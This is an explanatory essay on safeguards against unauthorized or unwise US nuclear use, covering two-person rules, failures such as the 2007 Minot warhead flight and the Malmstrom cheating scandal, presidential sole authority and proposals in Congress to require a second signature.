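A missile submarine has no second launch center to supply another vote. The captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, must both agree that the order is valid and jointly authorize the launch. The weapons officer must also confirm it. Certain crew members keep different launch keys in separate safes, and each can open only his own safe. Many others must prepare the boat and its missiles.

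A submarine crew now needs a code from outside to launch. Some of the necessary keys are in safes, and nobody on board has the combination until it arrives in the emergency action message. Older accounts say that a crew could launch without an outside code. That was accurate when Abrams wrote in 1986, but it had changed by 2001, when the journalist Douglas Waller published an account of three months aboard a Trident missile submarine.

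This code from outside provides some of the independent check that a second launch center provides for Minuteman. Everyone aboard a submarine serves under the same captain, so their agreement is less independent than that of two crews miles apart. The code makes up for this when nobody has ordered a launch, because the safes open only with the right combination. When a launch message arrives, the officers verify that it is authentic, as a Minuteman crew does. A valid order from the president comes with the combination, so the code does not restrain him.

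### Bombers and fighters

Bombers have carried a second-person switch since 1959. Strategic bombers now also have what the Department of Defense calls a "code enable system," which requires coded inputs before anyone can prepare the bombs or cruise missiles aboard for arming. For some weapon systems, the services also remove critical components and store them securely elsewhere until an emergency action message authorizes use. The department's manual does not describe what each member of a bomber crew does in the cockpit. No one may use a weapon without an authenticated order, even in an emergency that justifies breaking other safety rules.

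US nuclear bombs assigned to allied NATO fighters go through an additional handover. An American unit keeps custody of them until a valid order permits their transfer to the allied air force. The U.S. Air Force requires an American custodian to remain in the exclusion area even when the allied pilot is the only person vouching for those who enter. Allied personnel may serve on a two-person team if their own government screens them to an equivalent standard.

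The pair cannot always stay together after takeoff, because some of these aircraft have only one seat. The Air Force bars pilots with only interim certification from flying a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, but a fully certified pilot may fly one with no partner in the cockpit to notice a wrong or unauthorized act.

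## How have screening and two-person rules failed?

A two-person rule is a safeguard only if the second person checks. On 29 August 2007, airmen working in teams at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber that should have carried only missiles without warheads. The bomber flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next morning, and nobody aboard knew there were nuclear warheads under the left wing.

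### The warheads nobody looked for

The Air Force was retiring this type of missile, so technicians at Minot removed the warheads and bombers flew the missiles south on pylons, racks that hold six missiles each. According to *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, staff at Minot replaced one of the two pylons planned for this flight with another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They removed the warheads from the replacement, but the schedule crews used for their daily work still listed the original pylon, which still carried its warheads.

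Four groups should have noticed: the crew that opened the storage shelter, the crew that towed the pylon, the aircraft's ground crew chief and the flight crew. Major General Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* reconstructs what they did. The first two people into a shelter must inspect every missile inside, shining a flashlight through a small window to read the payload label. The sergeant who took charge said he gave this job to two colleagues, saw neither with a flashlight, and asked one whether the pylon was "good to go". The colleague said it was. One of the two later testified that nobody had told him to inspect anything and that he was new to the work. The pylon left the shelter about 22 minutes after the doors opened, though a proper inspection should have taken about 45 minutes.

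The people who came next relied on the people before them. The tow driver hooked up the pylon without checking it. The controller who approved the move didn't consult a database that would have shown the warheads, and his supervisor testified to never having trained controllers to do so. The bomber's radar navigator should have inspected all 12 missiles but looked at only one, on the pylon without warheads.

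One person, a maintenance supervisor, objected when she heard which pylon was moving, and told the handling section's deputy chief that it had never been through her shop. He checked a schedule, which did not list the pylon, and telephoned the tow team. The team's chief told him he had the wrong schedule. A second schedule and a whiteboard both listed the pylon, so the deputy chief let the move go ahead and never called the supervisor back. A section chief had copied the whiteboard from notes of a meeting that used the same mistaken slides, so it did not independently confirm the schedule. Raaberg summed up the supervisors' failure as "too much trust and no verification".

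The bad habits began before the flight. The Defense Science Board found that crews had begun hooking up trailers during the inspection to save time, and that some did not think "verify" meant physically looking. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed change of custody, with serial numbers, whenever bomber weapons passed between crews, though it kept the practice for missile warheads. Inspectors missed these problems, and Minot's bomber wing had passed six nuclear surety inspections since 1996 and failed one, over a different problem.

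A crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads about 36 hours after the first shelter opened at Minot, according to the U.S. Air Force's timeline. In the Defense Department's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton* (2007), Newton insisted that the weapons "were never unsecured". When reporters asked whether they had the protection that known nuclear weapons would have had, he replied only that they had been in airmen's hands and on a secure flight line. That is a weaker claim, because the airmen could not guard the weapons as nuclear without knowing that they were. The flight crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, but in an emergency it could have dropped them without knowing they carried nuclear warheads.

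### Partners who cover for each other

At Minot, people skipped checks that they assumed others had made. The two officers on a missile crew can also agree, aloud or tacitly, to ignore a rule. The Daily Herald's *Reported troubles in the nuclear force*, a summary of Associated Press reporting, describes two cases in 2013 in which the Air Force punished officers for opening a launch center's blast door while one of the two slept. That left only one person awake to protect the launch equipment and codes from anyone who came in through the open door.

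Neither partner has much reason to object to this, since one gets to sleep and the other avoids having to wake him. An officer who reports the lapse may also be reporting himself, and he may have to spend many more shifts underground with the same colleague. If they trade favors for months, each knows of violations the other could be punished for, so mutual observation gives both a reason to keep quiet. Two punished cases can't show how common the practice was, because a pair that stayed silent would normally have escaped notice.

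Other problems that year involved senior officers as well as missile crews. In April, Minot's missile wing judged 19 crew members temporarily unfit for duty, and its deputy commander of operations complained of "rot". In August, the missile wing at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana failed a safety and security inspection, though it passed a repeat in October. Under the reliability program, commanders are supposed to look for problems such as drinking and gambling debts in their subordinates. That October, the Navy admiral who was second-in-command at US Strategic Command lost his post amid a gambling investigation, and two days later the Air Force fired the general in charge of all Minuteman missiles amid an investigation of an alcohol-related complaint.

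### Shared misconduct

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers to monthly proficiency tests, some by text message. Investigators found the cheating while looking into drug use. Some officers who had not cheated knew about it and said nothing. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James and Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson presented the official investigation's results at a Defense Department (2014) briefing on 27 March. About 100 officers, roughly half the base's launch crews, had come under suspicion, and the cheating went back to 2011. Nine commanders lost their posts, and the head of the wing resigned.

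The investigation blamed a culture in which commanders treated perfect scores as the way to get promoted. Officers who could have reached the 90 percent pass mark cheated to get 100. When the Air Force retested its missile crews, more than nine in ten passed, so most of those who cheated probably knew the material well enough to pass. Cheating could still weaken the two-person rule, because two officers who take an answer from the same text message may share an error that neither would catch.

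Drug use can create similar loyalties. At F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, airmen in the force that guards the missiles bought, sold and used LSD in 2015 and 2016. The Air Force disciplined 14 airmen, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing the drug. Prosecutors did not allege that anyone took it on duty, but one airman admitted that he could not have responded to an emergency recall while under its influence. The Air Force discovered the group because a member posted a video of himself smoking marijuana. Standard military drug tests had not covered LSD since 2006, which weakened the only check on drug use that didn't rely on colleagues to report it.

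Abrams described a larger group in an Army nuclear missile battalion in the early 1980s, where congressional investigators identified four marijuana dealers. The married couple who ran the business said that 125 others in the unit were users. Of these, 23 were in the reliability program and stayed in it because officials lacked hard evidence against them. If a commander in such a unit pairs two users, each has a strong reason not to draw attention to the other.

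### An insider who looked reliable

Screening also has trouble detecting people who set out to deceive the screeners. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in late 1967. He had served on missile submarines before working at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force, where he handled the keys that protected its messages. After he retired in 1976, he kept supplying the Soviets through a friend, Jerry Whitworth, and later through his brother and son. The FBI arrested him in May 1985.

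Walker showed some of the usual warning signs. He was losing money on a bar when he started spying. Yet his superiors praised his loyalty and integrity, and when his background check came due for renewal, he forged the paperwork. His former wife, who had known about the spying for years, finally reported him to the FBI. A Defense Department commission led by Richard Stilwell, a retired general, concluded in November 1985 that the department had given too many people security clearances and reinvestigated them too seldom.

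Walker and Whitworth could copy keys because they were often alone with them. The armed forces later required two people to control top-secret keying material, which would have made this kind of theft much harder. The rule might not have stopped Walker altogether, since he was good at recruiting people he trusted. His case shows that a disloyal man could hold a sensitive post for years. But he did not try to launch anything, so it is not evidence that he could have got past the launch codes and the other people needed to fire a missile.

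### Why a second person may add little

Scott Sagan's 2004 paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argues that adding guards or backup devices can make a dangerous system less safe. One reason is that a single cause may disable several backups at once. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), describes a 1961 accident that fits this pattern, in which a B-52 broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The accident disabled three of the four safety switches on one bomb, and the fourth prevented a detonation.

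The arithmetic for people is similar. Suppose two checkers each miss a fault one time in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in 10,000. But suppose one in ten of each checker's misses comes from something that affects both, such as a wrong schedule or a bad habit learned from the same instructor. Both will then miss the fault about one time in 900, which is still far better than one checker alone. A third checker with the same weakness improves the figure only to about one in 1,000, and a fourth makes almost no difference.

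People also shirk when others share a duty, as they did at Minot. Unlike a machine with a backup, a navigator may well relax if he believes three crews have already inspected his missiles. More guards also mean more potential traitors. Sagan's example was Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, whom two of her bodyguards murdered in 1984.

Finally, he argues that extra protection encourages people to take more risk. Minot kept missiles with and without warheads in the same shelter, which the rules allowed. This seemed acceptable only because someone was expected to inspect each missile before moving it, but it made a missed inspection much more dangerous.

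Military life adds further common causes of failure. Rowan reports Sagan's view that launch officers belong to something close to a "total institution", which isolates its members from society and subjects them to intense discipline and socialization. This can produce excessive loyalty and secrecy, and sometimes cover-ups of safety problems to protect the institution's reputation. Two missile officers on the same base have usually taken the same course and tests, may live near each other, and depend on the same commanders for promotion. A second launch center miles away is a better check because its crew can't be bullied in person, but at Malmstrom officers in different centers had been sharing test answers.

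### What changed afterwards

After the Minot flight, the Air Force removed the commanders of Minot's bomber wing and its maintenance group, and an operations commander at Barksdale. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed custody transfers and storing nuclear weapons apart from missiles with other payloads. It also blamed years of declining attention to the nuclear mission. In 1990 generals and senior civilians worked on nuclear matters every day, but by 2007 the most senior person doing so in many headquarters was a colonel. B-52 and weapons crews typically estimated that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission.

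In March 2008 the Air Force revealed a second blunder. It had mistakenly sent four Minuteman nose cone assemblies, without nuclear material, to Taiwan in 2006. In response, Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked the Air Force secretary and chief of staff to resign, and the service later disciplined six generals and nine colonels, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Disciplines 15 Senior Officers in Nuclear Nose Cone Fiasco* (2008). The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management's *Phase I Report*, which Gates commissioned, describes a "serious erosion" of focus, expertise and discipline. The Air Force then created Global Strike Command, which Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, compares to the old Strategic Air Command because it concentrates on nuclear forces.

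More supervision did not always help. Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, reports that the board returned to the subject three and a half years after the Minot flight, found both progress and serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. This fits what happened at Malmstrom, where the pressure for perfect scores gave officers a reason to hide their weaknesses. After the cheating scandal, the Air Force began grading the monthly tests as pass or fail, so that a perfect score no longer helped anyone's career. These reforms may have reduced cheating, but the LSD ring at F.E. Warren operated after they had begun, so they had not ended the silence among colleagues that let misconduct continue.

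### What a clean record can prove

There are no known unauthorized US nuclear launches and, according to Rowan's chapter in Ahn and colleagues, no known close calls of that kind. Defenders of the system can also point out that its layers worked, since the Barksdale crew found the warheads and the bomber's crew could not have armed them in flight. Rowan quotes a former Air Force chief of staff who called the possibility of an unauthorized missile launch "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". Two former defense secretaries, Robert McNamara and William Perry, said luck was part of the reason nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

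The absence of an unauthorized launch in the roughly 65 years since the United States adopted its two-person rules is strong evidence against a high risk, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. Suppose, for simplicity, that the risk was the same every year. If it was one in 20, the chance of getting through the whole period without a launch was only about 4 percent, so the annual risk was probably lower than that. The chance was 52 percent if the annual risk was one in 100, and 94 percent if it was one in 1,000. Someone who began by thinking these last two risks equally likely should now favor the lower one by less than two to one, although the higher is ten times as large.

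Counting shifts instead of years barely changes the estimated yearly risk. Minuteman crews have probably completed well over a million shifts without an unauthorized launch, which implies a tiny risk per shift, but the yearly risk is that figure multiplied by the many thousands of shifts they work each year.

If nobody has ever seriously attempted an unauthorized launch, the record does not show whether a second officer would stop one. The lack of attempts might mean that screening keeps out people who would try, or that very few people would want to.

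Smaller failures are more informative because there are more of them. If each of the four groups at Minot had independently missed the warheads one time in 100, all four would have missed them once in 100 million such moves. The Air Force has made far fewer moves than that, so it is much more likely that the checks shared a weakness. The checks in a launch procedure that depends on similar people might share one too.

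Official risk estimates can't fully settle the matter. The Defense Department analyzes how an unauthorized launch might happen, but Rowan found no public account of how it uses the results or what standards it applies. She also notes that the same organizations build and operate the arsenal and assess its safety. Estimates of human error can be little more than guesses. In one published example, an analyst gave a Navy operator a one-in-a-million chance of error at a particular step because the operator was "well trained", but offered no supporting data.

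Even a perfect record against unauthorized launches would not show what happens when the order is genuine. Rowan credits the safe outcome of past false alarms to the caution of individuals, some of whom broke protocol, but those people doubted a warning of attack, not a launch order. No US president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, so no modern launch crew has had to decide whether to carry out an order it knew was authentic.

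## Does anyone have to agree with the US president?

Nobody has to agree with a US president who orders a nuclear strike. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither military leaders nor Congress has to approve the order, and neither can overrule it. Several people handle the order before it reaches the crews, and they can advise, ask questions and cause delay. How much this could achieve depends largely on whether an attack is already under way.

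### How the decision became one person's

The first nuclear attack did not follow the procedure a president would use now. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's study for the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs how the order came about. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted it, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. On 25 July 1945 the army sent it to the air commander in the Pacific, directing him to bomb one of four Japanese cities once the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more bombs as they became ready. President Truman let the plan go ahead, and Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

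Presidential control of nuclear weapons began on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Truman ordered a stop to their use. Groves had reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The army chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". According to a cabinet member's diary, Truman said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

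In 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the military pressed for custody of the atomic bombs. Truman refused, telling his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The weapons had no coded locks yet, so whoever held them could use them. On 16 September the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of NSC-30. NSC-30 left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". This is the origin of sole authority, the president's power to order nuclear use without anyone else's consent.

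US allies wanted a say in the use of nuclear weapons but didn't get a binding one. In 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked President Truman for a written promise of consultation, but Truman said only that he wished to keep him informed. In 1958 President Eisenhower agreed to procedures for joint decisions with Britain, but they depended on the "circumstances at the time". NATO's 1962 guidelines promised consultation "if time permits".

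Defenders of sole authority now mainly argue that one person can respond quickly to a surprise attack, whereas Truman wanted to keep the bomb from being used unnecessarily. The older purpose remains, and Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, counts sole authority among the measures meant to guard against rogue commanders. The Defense Department's November 2024 report to Congress on nuclear employment strategy, under President Biden, reaffirmed that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment".

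### Authority given away in advance

For part of the Cold War, some senior commanders could also order a nuclear strike. Under a practice called predelegation, presidents authorized them in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Eisenhower began in April 1956 by authorizing air defense forces to use them against bombers attacking the United States. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to try.

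Predelegation allowed the US to retaliate even if a Soviet strike on Washington killed the president before he could give the order. It also made nuclear use depend on the judgment of more people. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later wrote that the US commander in the Pacific lost contact with Washington for part of nearly every day. Ellsberg added that this commander had passed his authority on to officers below him, whose own links to his headquarters often failed.

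Predelegation has the opposite effect to a two-person rule. Suppose each of seven people independently has a one-in-100 chance of ordering a needless strike during a crisis. If any one of them can give the order, the chance of a needless strike is about 7 percent. If two particular people must both agree, it is one in 10,000. A commander who used his advance authority rashly could still be following the president's instructions, and so breaking no rule.

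Later presidents pulled the authority back. One set of standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, whichever country was responsible. President Johnson revised those orders in October 1968, after every adviser present recommended it. The last formal predelegation appears to have ended in 1992, when the head of North American air defense lost a restricted authority to use low-yield weapons. In 1997 the Defense Department finished fitting submarine missiles with coded controls that keep a crew from launching on its own.

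General Robert Kehler, who led US Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognized that the risks of predelegation outweighed its benefits. Better warning and communications also made predelegation easier to give up. But the details are secret, so outsiders cannot verify that no predelegation instructions exist today.

### The path of an order under attack

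A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Detecting the launch and sending out a response would use up much of this time. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

Infrared satellites would detect the launch almost instantly. Ground stations would pass the data to Strategic Command, the US-Canadian air defense command in Colorado and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Officers there would judge how likely the attack was to be real. Kehler said that increasingly senior people examine the warning before anyone brings in the president. They can catch a false alarm at this stage, though in a massive surprise attack they would probably contact him at once. Ground radars could confirm the missiles' tracks about ten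 minutes after launch, but the president might decide before then.

The president would then join an emergency conference with advisers such as the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command. They would describe the attack and his options. He does not need their agreement or have to ask for their advice, and any of them might be unreachable.

If the president wanted to discuss a strike, the duty officer in charge of the command center would convene a formal "nuclear decision conference". A military aide who is always near the president carries the "football", a satchel containing a book of prepared options. Lawyers help prepare these options, so the president could pick one without waiting for a new legal review. If he wanted something else, Strategic Command could draw up a new plan. Lawyers and planners at Strategic Command, the Joint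 Staff and the defense secretary's office would review it before it came back to him. They could do this fairly quickly for a strike with a few weapons, but not for one with hundreds.

To give the order, the president would read out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code identifies him as the president, and nobody else has to supply a matching one to signal agreement. Losing the card could cause a delay, but it would delay a justified order as much as a reckless one. After the attempt on President Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from a trash can.

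Staff at the command center would turn the order into an emergency action message, reportedly about 150 characters long, giving the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes the crews need. Sending it could take as little as a minute. Somebody at the center would have to prepare and send the message, and could in practice hesitate or refuse, but the procedure does not require that person's consent. The crews would then authenticate the message and launch, as their procedures require. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after the order arrived and submarine missiles after about 15 minutes, and nobody could recall or disarm them in flight.

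The president does not have to launch in those few minutes. Submarines at sea and any bombers that had already left their bases would survive the attack. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina argue that the system still pushes the president toward launching early, because he could lose the land-based missiles by waiting. Defenders of prompt launch reply that he can choose to wait, and that no president is likely to treat an ambiguous warning as proof of an all-out attack.

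### When the president wakes the military

In testimony to the Senate, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished cases where "the military wake up the President" from those where the president wakes up the military. In the second kind, the president wants to use nuclear weapons although no missiles are on their way. The order would take the same route as in the first, but without a deadline.

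Kehler would have started by asking his own operations center why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. He told Knight-Boyle that if no crisis explained the call, whoever received the order should tell the president they needed more information rather than say "no." The command center could also convene other advisers. Feaver similarly said that the president would need many people to cooperate and that their questions would slow him down. These are opportunities to make the president reconsider, but they depend on officers choosing to use them. No rule sets a waiting period or specifies whom the president must persuade.

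Most realistic cases lie between a surprise attack and an unprompted order. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president who went mad one day and ordered a launch. He saw much less protection against a president who became erratic during a war. In a war, the military already expects orders to use force, and the president can more easily make a legal case for a strike. Weaver said, for example, that he would consider a strike proportionate if it killed 7 million Russian civilians but saved 170 million American ones, provided the president could show that it would have that effect.

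A president could also shorten the discussion by claiming that an enemy was about to attack. Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense, told senators that an attack would be fairly clearly imminent if missiles were on launch pads and good intelligence showed that an enemy meant to fire them at the United States. Other cases fall along a continuum, down to a preventive war against a country that might become dangerous later. A president who wanted to strike would be pressing his own view of where a case falls.

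### The testimony of 2017

Kehler, Feaver and McKeon appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 14 November 2017. President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" that August, and the committee's senior Democrat, Benjamin Cardin, said people at his town hall meetings kept asking whether a president could really order a nuclear attack without any controls. He believed the answer was yes. According to the committee's hearing record, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the foreign affairs committees of Congress had not met on the subject since 1976.

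Kehler testified that the military "does not blindly follow orders". Under the law of war, a nuclear strike, like any other, must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Cardin asked whether Kehler, as head of Strategic Command, could have disobeyed a president's order for a disproportionate first strike. Kehler said yes, because the military must refuse an illegal order. He added that he would have had to judge for himself whether the order was legal, even if the White House told him that it was.

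Senator Ron Johnson asked Kehler about an order that had bypassed the usual consultations. Kehler did not consider such an order automatically illegal, but he said he would have raised a question and told the president he was not ready to proceed. "And then what happens?" Johnson asked. Kehler said he did not know exactly, because nobody had ever faced the situation.

McKeon said the president could then tell the defense secretary to order the commander to carry out the strike. If the commander still resisted, McKeon said, "you either get a new Secretary of Defense or get a new commander". He thought this would be a real constitutional crisis. So a refusal at the top might delay the strike and draw public attention, but a determined president could look for a replacement who would comply.

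Senator Todd Young could not tell whether an officer should refuse an order only if no reasonable person could find the strike proportionate, or on some lower standard. He also knew of no training that taught officers to apply the legal principles to different situations. McKeon knew of no strict standard. Feaver said that officers presume an order is legal if it comes from a competent authority through the chain of command. That presumption would be especially strong for an option from the president's book, because lawyers helped to prepare it. But the lawyers cannot determine in advance whether a strike would be lawful, because its necessity and proportionality depend on the circumstances when it is ordered.

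The hearing is good evidence of how a former commander understood his duty, but not of what a serving one would do. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead more often to consultations and changes in the order than to a refusal. Neither prospect reassured Senator Edward Markey, who told the hearing that Americans should not have to trust the generals to be a check on the president.

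### Schlesinger and Milley

On two reported occasions, a senior official tried to add someone to the process informally. In 1974, as President Nixon's position collapsed over Watergate, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger became worried by Nixon's behavior. He reportedly told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. Knight-Boyle takes the story from Schlesinger's New York Times obituary, published 40 years later, and does not cite a written order, so there is some doubt about exactly what Schlesinger said and to whom.

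Schlesinger was in the chain of command, which McKeon described as running from the president through the defense secretary to the head of Strategic Command. But this did not give him the power to block a presidential order, and Kissinger was not in the chain. According to Knight-Boyle, officers would not have been obliged to follow Schlesinger's instruction. If Nixon had given an order, an officer who waited for Schlesinger's approval might have been disobeying the president.

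General Mark Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when a crowd of President Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Milley reviewed the launch procedures with officers in the nuclear command system and advised them to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. He had also phoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack.

People disagree about whether Milley was reminding officers of the procedure or adding himself to it. In a memorandum to Congress that September, he wrote that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command". If the president ordered a launch, he explained, the chairman would join the decision conference, help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed" of its implications. By that account, he was asking only for his normal role as an adviser.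 But if the officers understood that they should not act until he had joined the call, he had in effect created a delay that the president had not approved.

Either way, Milley had no legal power to stop a launch. His request could still have mattered, since it would have given an already uneasy officer at the command center a reason to call him. But an informal arrangement works only if the officers go along with it, and the president can cancel it as soon as he hears of it. Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, wrote in 2017 that counting on officers to disobey without clear legal support is "both unreliable and fraught with bad constitutional and policy implications."

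### Proposals for a second signature

Betts and Waxman proposed a rule requiring the defense secretary to certify that a launch order was valid, meaning that it came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Either official could name someone to act for them. The rule would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack". Other proposals would require the president to get Congress's consent before using nuclear weapons first.

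Critics argue that getting a second signature would take too long. This is a strong objection to requiring one for retaliation, and those who want the president to consult more widely generally accept it. Exempting responses to an enemy attack would mostly address the objection, but somebody would have to decide whether the exemption applies. If an enemy has fueled its missiles but not fired them, the president and the attorney general might disagree, and the crews might not know whose view to follow. Supporters can reply that officers already have to consider whether an attack is imminent when they judge an order's legality. A written rule would at least specify who decides.

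Requiring a second signature could also weaken deterrence. An enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off the second signer, though the exemption should remove that hope once an attack had begun. A restriction on first use would still weaken any threat to answer a conventional invasion of an ally with nuclear weapons, and the United States has never promised not to use them first. That loss matters only if the threat is needed. In January 2017 Biden, then vice president, said it was hard to imagine a plausible scenario in which the United States would have to use nuclear weapons first.

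The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but only Congress can declare war. In a letter to Biden that the Office of Senator Markey (2024) released, Markey and Representative Ted Lieu argued that "there is no clearer act of war than the first use of nuclear weapons". McKeon testified that starting a war with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would require authorization from Congress, whatever weapons the president used. But he remarked that "hard cases make bad law" and was wary of making the president get a formal sign-off from another official.

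Knight-Boyle also objects on constitutional grounds that a law limiting nuclear use during a war already under way might interfere with the president's command of the forces, and that a certification requirement would in practice give unelected officials a veto over an elected president. Betts and Waxman's version is narrower than a general veto, since the officials would judge only whether the order was authentic and lawful, not whether it was wise. The courts may never settle the argument. *Can Congress Limit the President's Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons* (2017), a legal analysis by the Congressional Research Service, describes judges as reluctant to decide disputes between Congress and the president over war powers.

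The signer must also be independent to restrain the president. Presidents choose and can dismiss their defense secretaries and attorneys general, so a president set on a strike could appoint people who would certify it. Senator Tom Udall suggested the vice president, whom the president cannot fire. Congress would be more independent, but it is slow and could not easily keep a planned strike secret. Relying on any single signer might leave the country unable to act if that person died or could not be found, which is presumably why Betts and Waxman allowed for substitutes.

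Some reformers would rather give the president more time to decide than require a second person to agree. Perry and Collina propose taking land-based missiles off alert and giving up the option to launch them on warning of an attack. Weaver objects that Minuteman guidance systems often fail to restart after technicians switch them off, and that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert. Feaver has suggested better missile defenses, though Russia and China have cited US defenses as a reason for building new nuclear weapons. More time would help prevent a launch based on a false alarm, but it would do much less to stop a president who still wanted to strike after thinking it over.

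### The bills before Congress in 2026

None of these restrictions had become law by the summer of 2026. The best known is Markey and Lieu's Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which would bar a president from launching a nuclear first strike without authorization from Congress. The Council for a Livable World (2017) points out that a version dates from 2016, when Barack Obama was president, so its sponsors did not write it only with Trump in mind.

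They introduced the current version in January 2025. The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) lists Markey and six other senators as sponsors, none of them Republican. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 still showed the bill in committee in March 2026. Markey also drafted a restriction on first strikes as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. Senate, 2025).

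A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 is closer to Betts and Waxman's idea. Knight-Boyle describes it as requiring the defense secretary to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike is valid and legal. According to congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, the bill would withhold federal money from any first strike without that certification. It makes exceptions for war, for a response to a nuclear attack, and for cases where warning systems detect a missile heading for the United States or an ally. Because of the exception for war, the bill would do little about the erratic wartime president who worries Weaver.

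Two further bills, one in each chamber, would make it US policy not to use nuclear weapons first. An earlier, weaker bill by Representative Elissa Slotkin would have required the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war (ProPublica, *H.R.8902*, 2022). It did not get past committee.

None of these measures has won a majority in Congress, despite public unease. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, reported in 2023, 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority. Knight-Boyle doubts that such a bill could pass both chambers even in favorable political conditions. A president could require a second signature without Congress, but the next president could drop the requirement. If the bills introduced in 2025 do not pass before the current Congress ends in January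 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

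## Could the people below refuse, and how many would it take?

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to serve on a Minuteman missile crew. He asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. Richard Nixon was in office, and the Watergate scandal was growing. The Air Force pulled Hering out of training. When he got no satisfactory answer, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership".

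Hering appealed. The Air Force told a board of inquiry that an officer who carries out a launch order has no "need to know" whether it is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being", and that an officer turning his key could not tell whether he was keeping his oath. The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975.

People still disagree about whether Hering would have obeyed a real launch order. General Russell Dougherty, who led the Strategic Air Command in 1975, said that Hering had always attached conditions to his promise to turn the key. Hering said in 2017 that he had always been committed to following orders, but would have done so with a troubled conscience unless somebody explained what checks there were on the president. By Hering's account, the Air Force dismissed him for asking about the person giving the order, even though he was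 willing to launch. Dougherty's account suggests that he might have refused. Either way, other officers could conclude that they should keep such questions to themselves.

### What the law asks of a launch crew

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the federal law that governs the armed forces, requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. According to Knight-Boyle, the penalty for disobeying a lawful order is up to five years' confinement in peacetime and up to death in wartime. The Conversation's *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) explains that troops who carry out a "manifestly unlawful" order can be prosecuted, and that following a superior's orders is no defense. An order is manifestly unlawful if any ordinary person would recognize it as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners.

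Colangelo (2018), in *Duty to Disobey*, argues that service members have a legal duty to disobey illegal nuclear strike orders and may face criminal and civil liability if they carry them out. He reasons that nuclear weapons harm civilians in ways that conventional weapons do not, which changes how the laws of war apply to them. The United States used to deny that those laws covered nuclear weapons but now accepts that they do. Dill and Sagan (2025) examine the effects of this shift in *Creeds and Contestation*. Official guidance in 2013 required nuclear plans to comply with the laws of war and committed the United States not to intentionally target civilians. An order to destroy a city simply to kill the people in it would violate the law and that policy.

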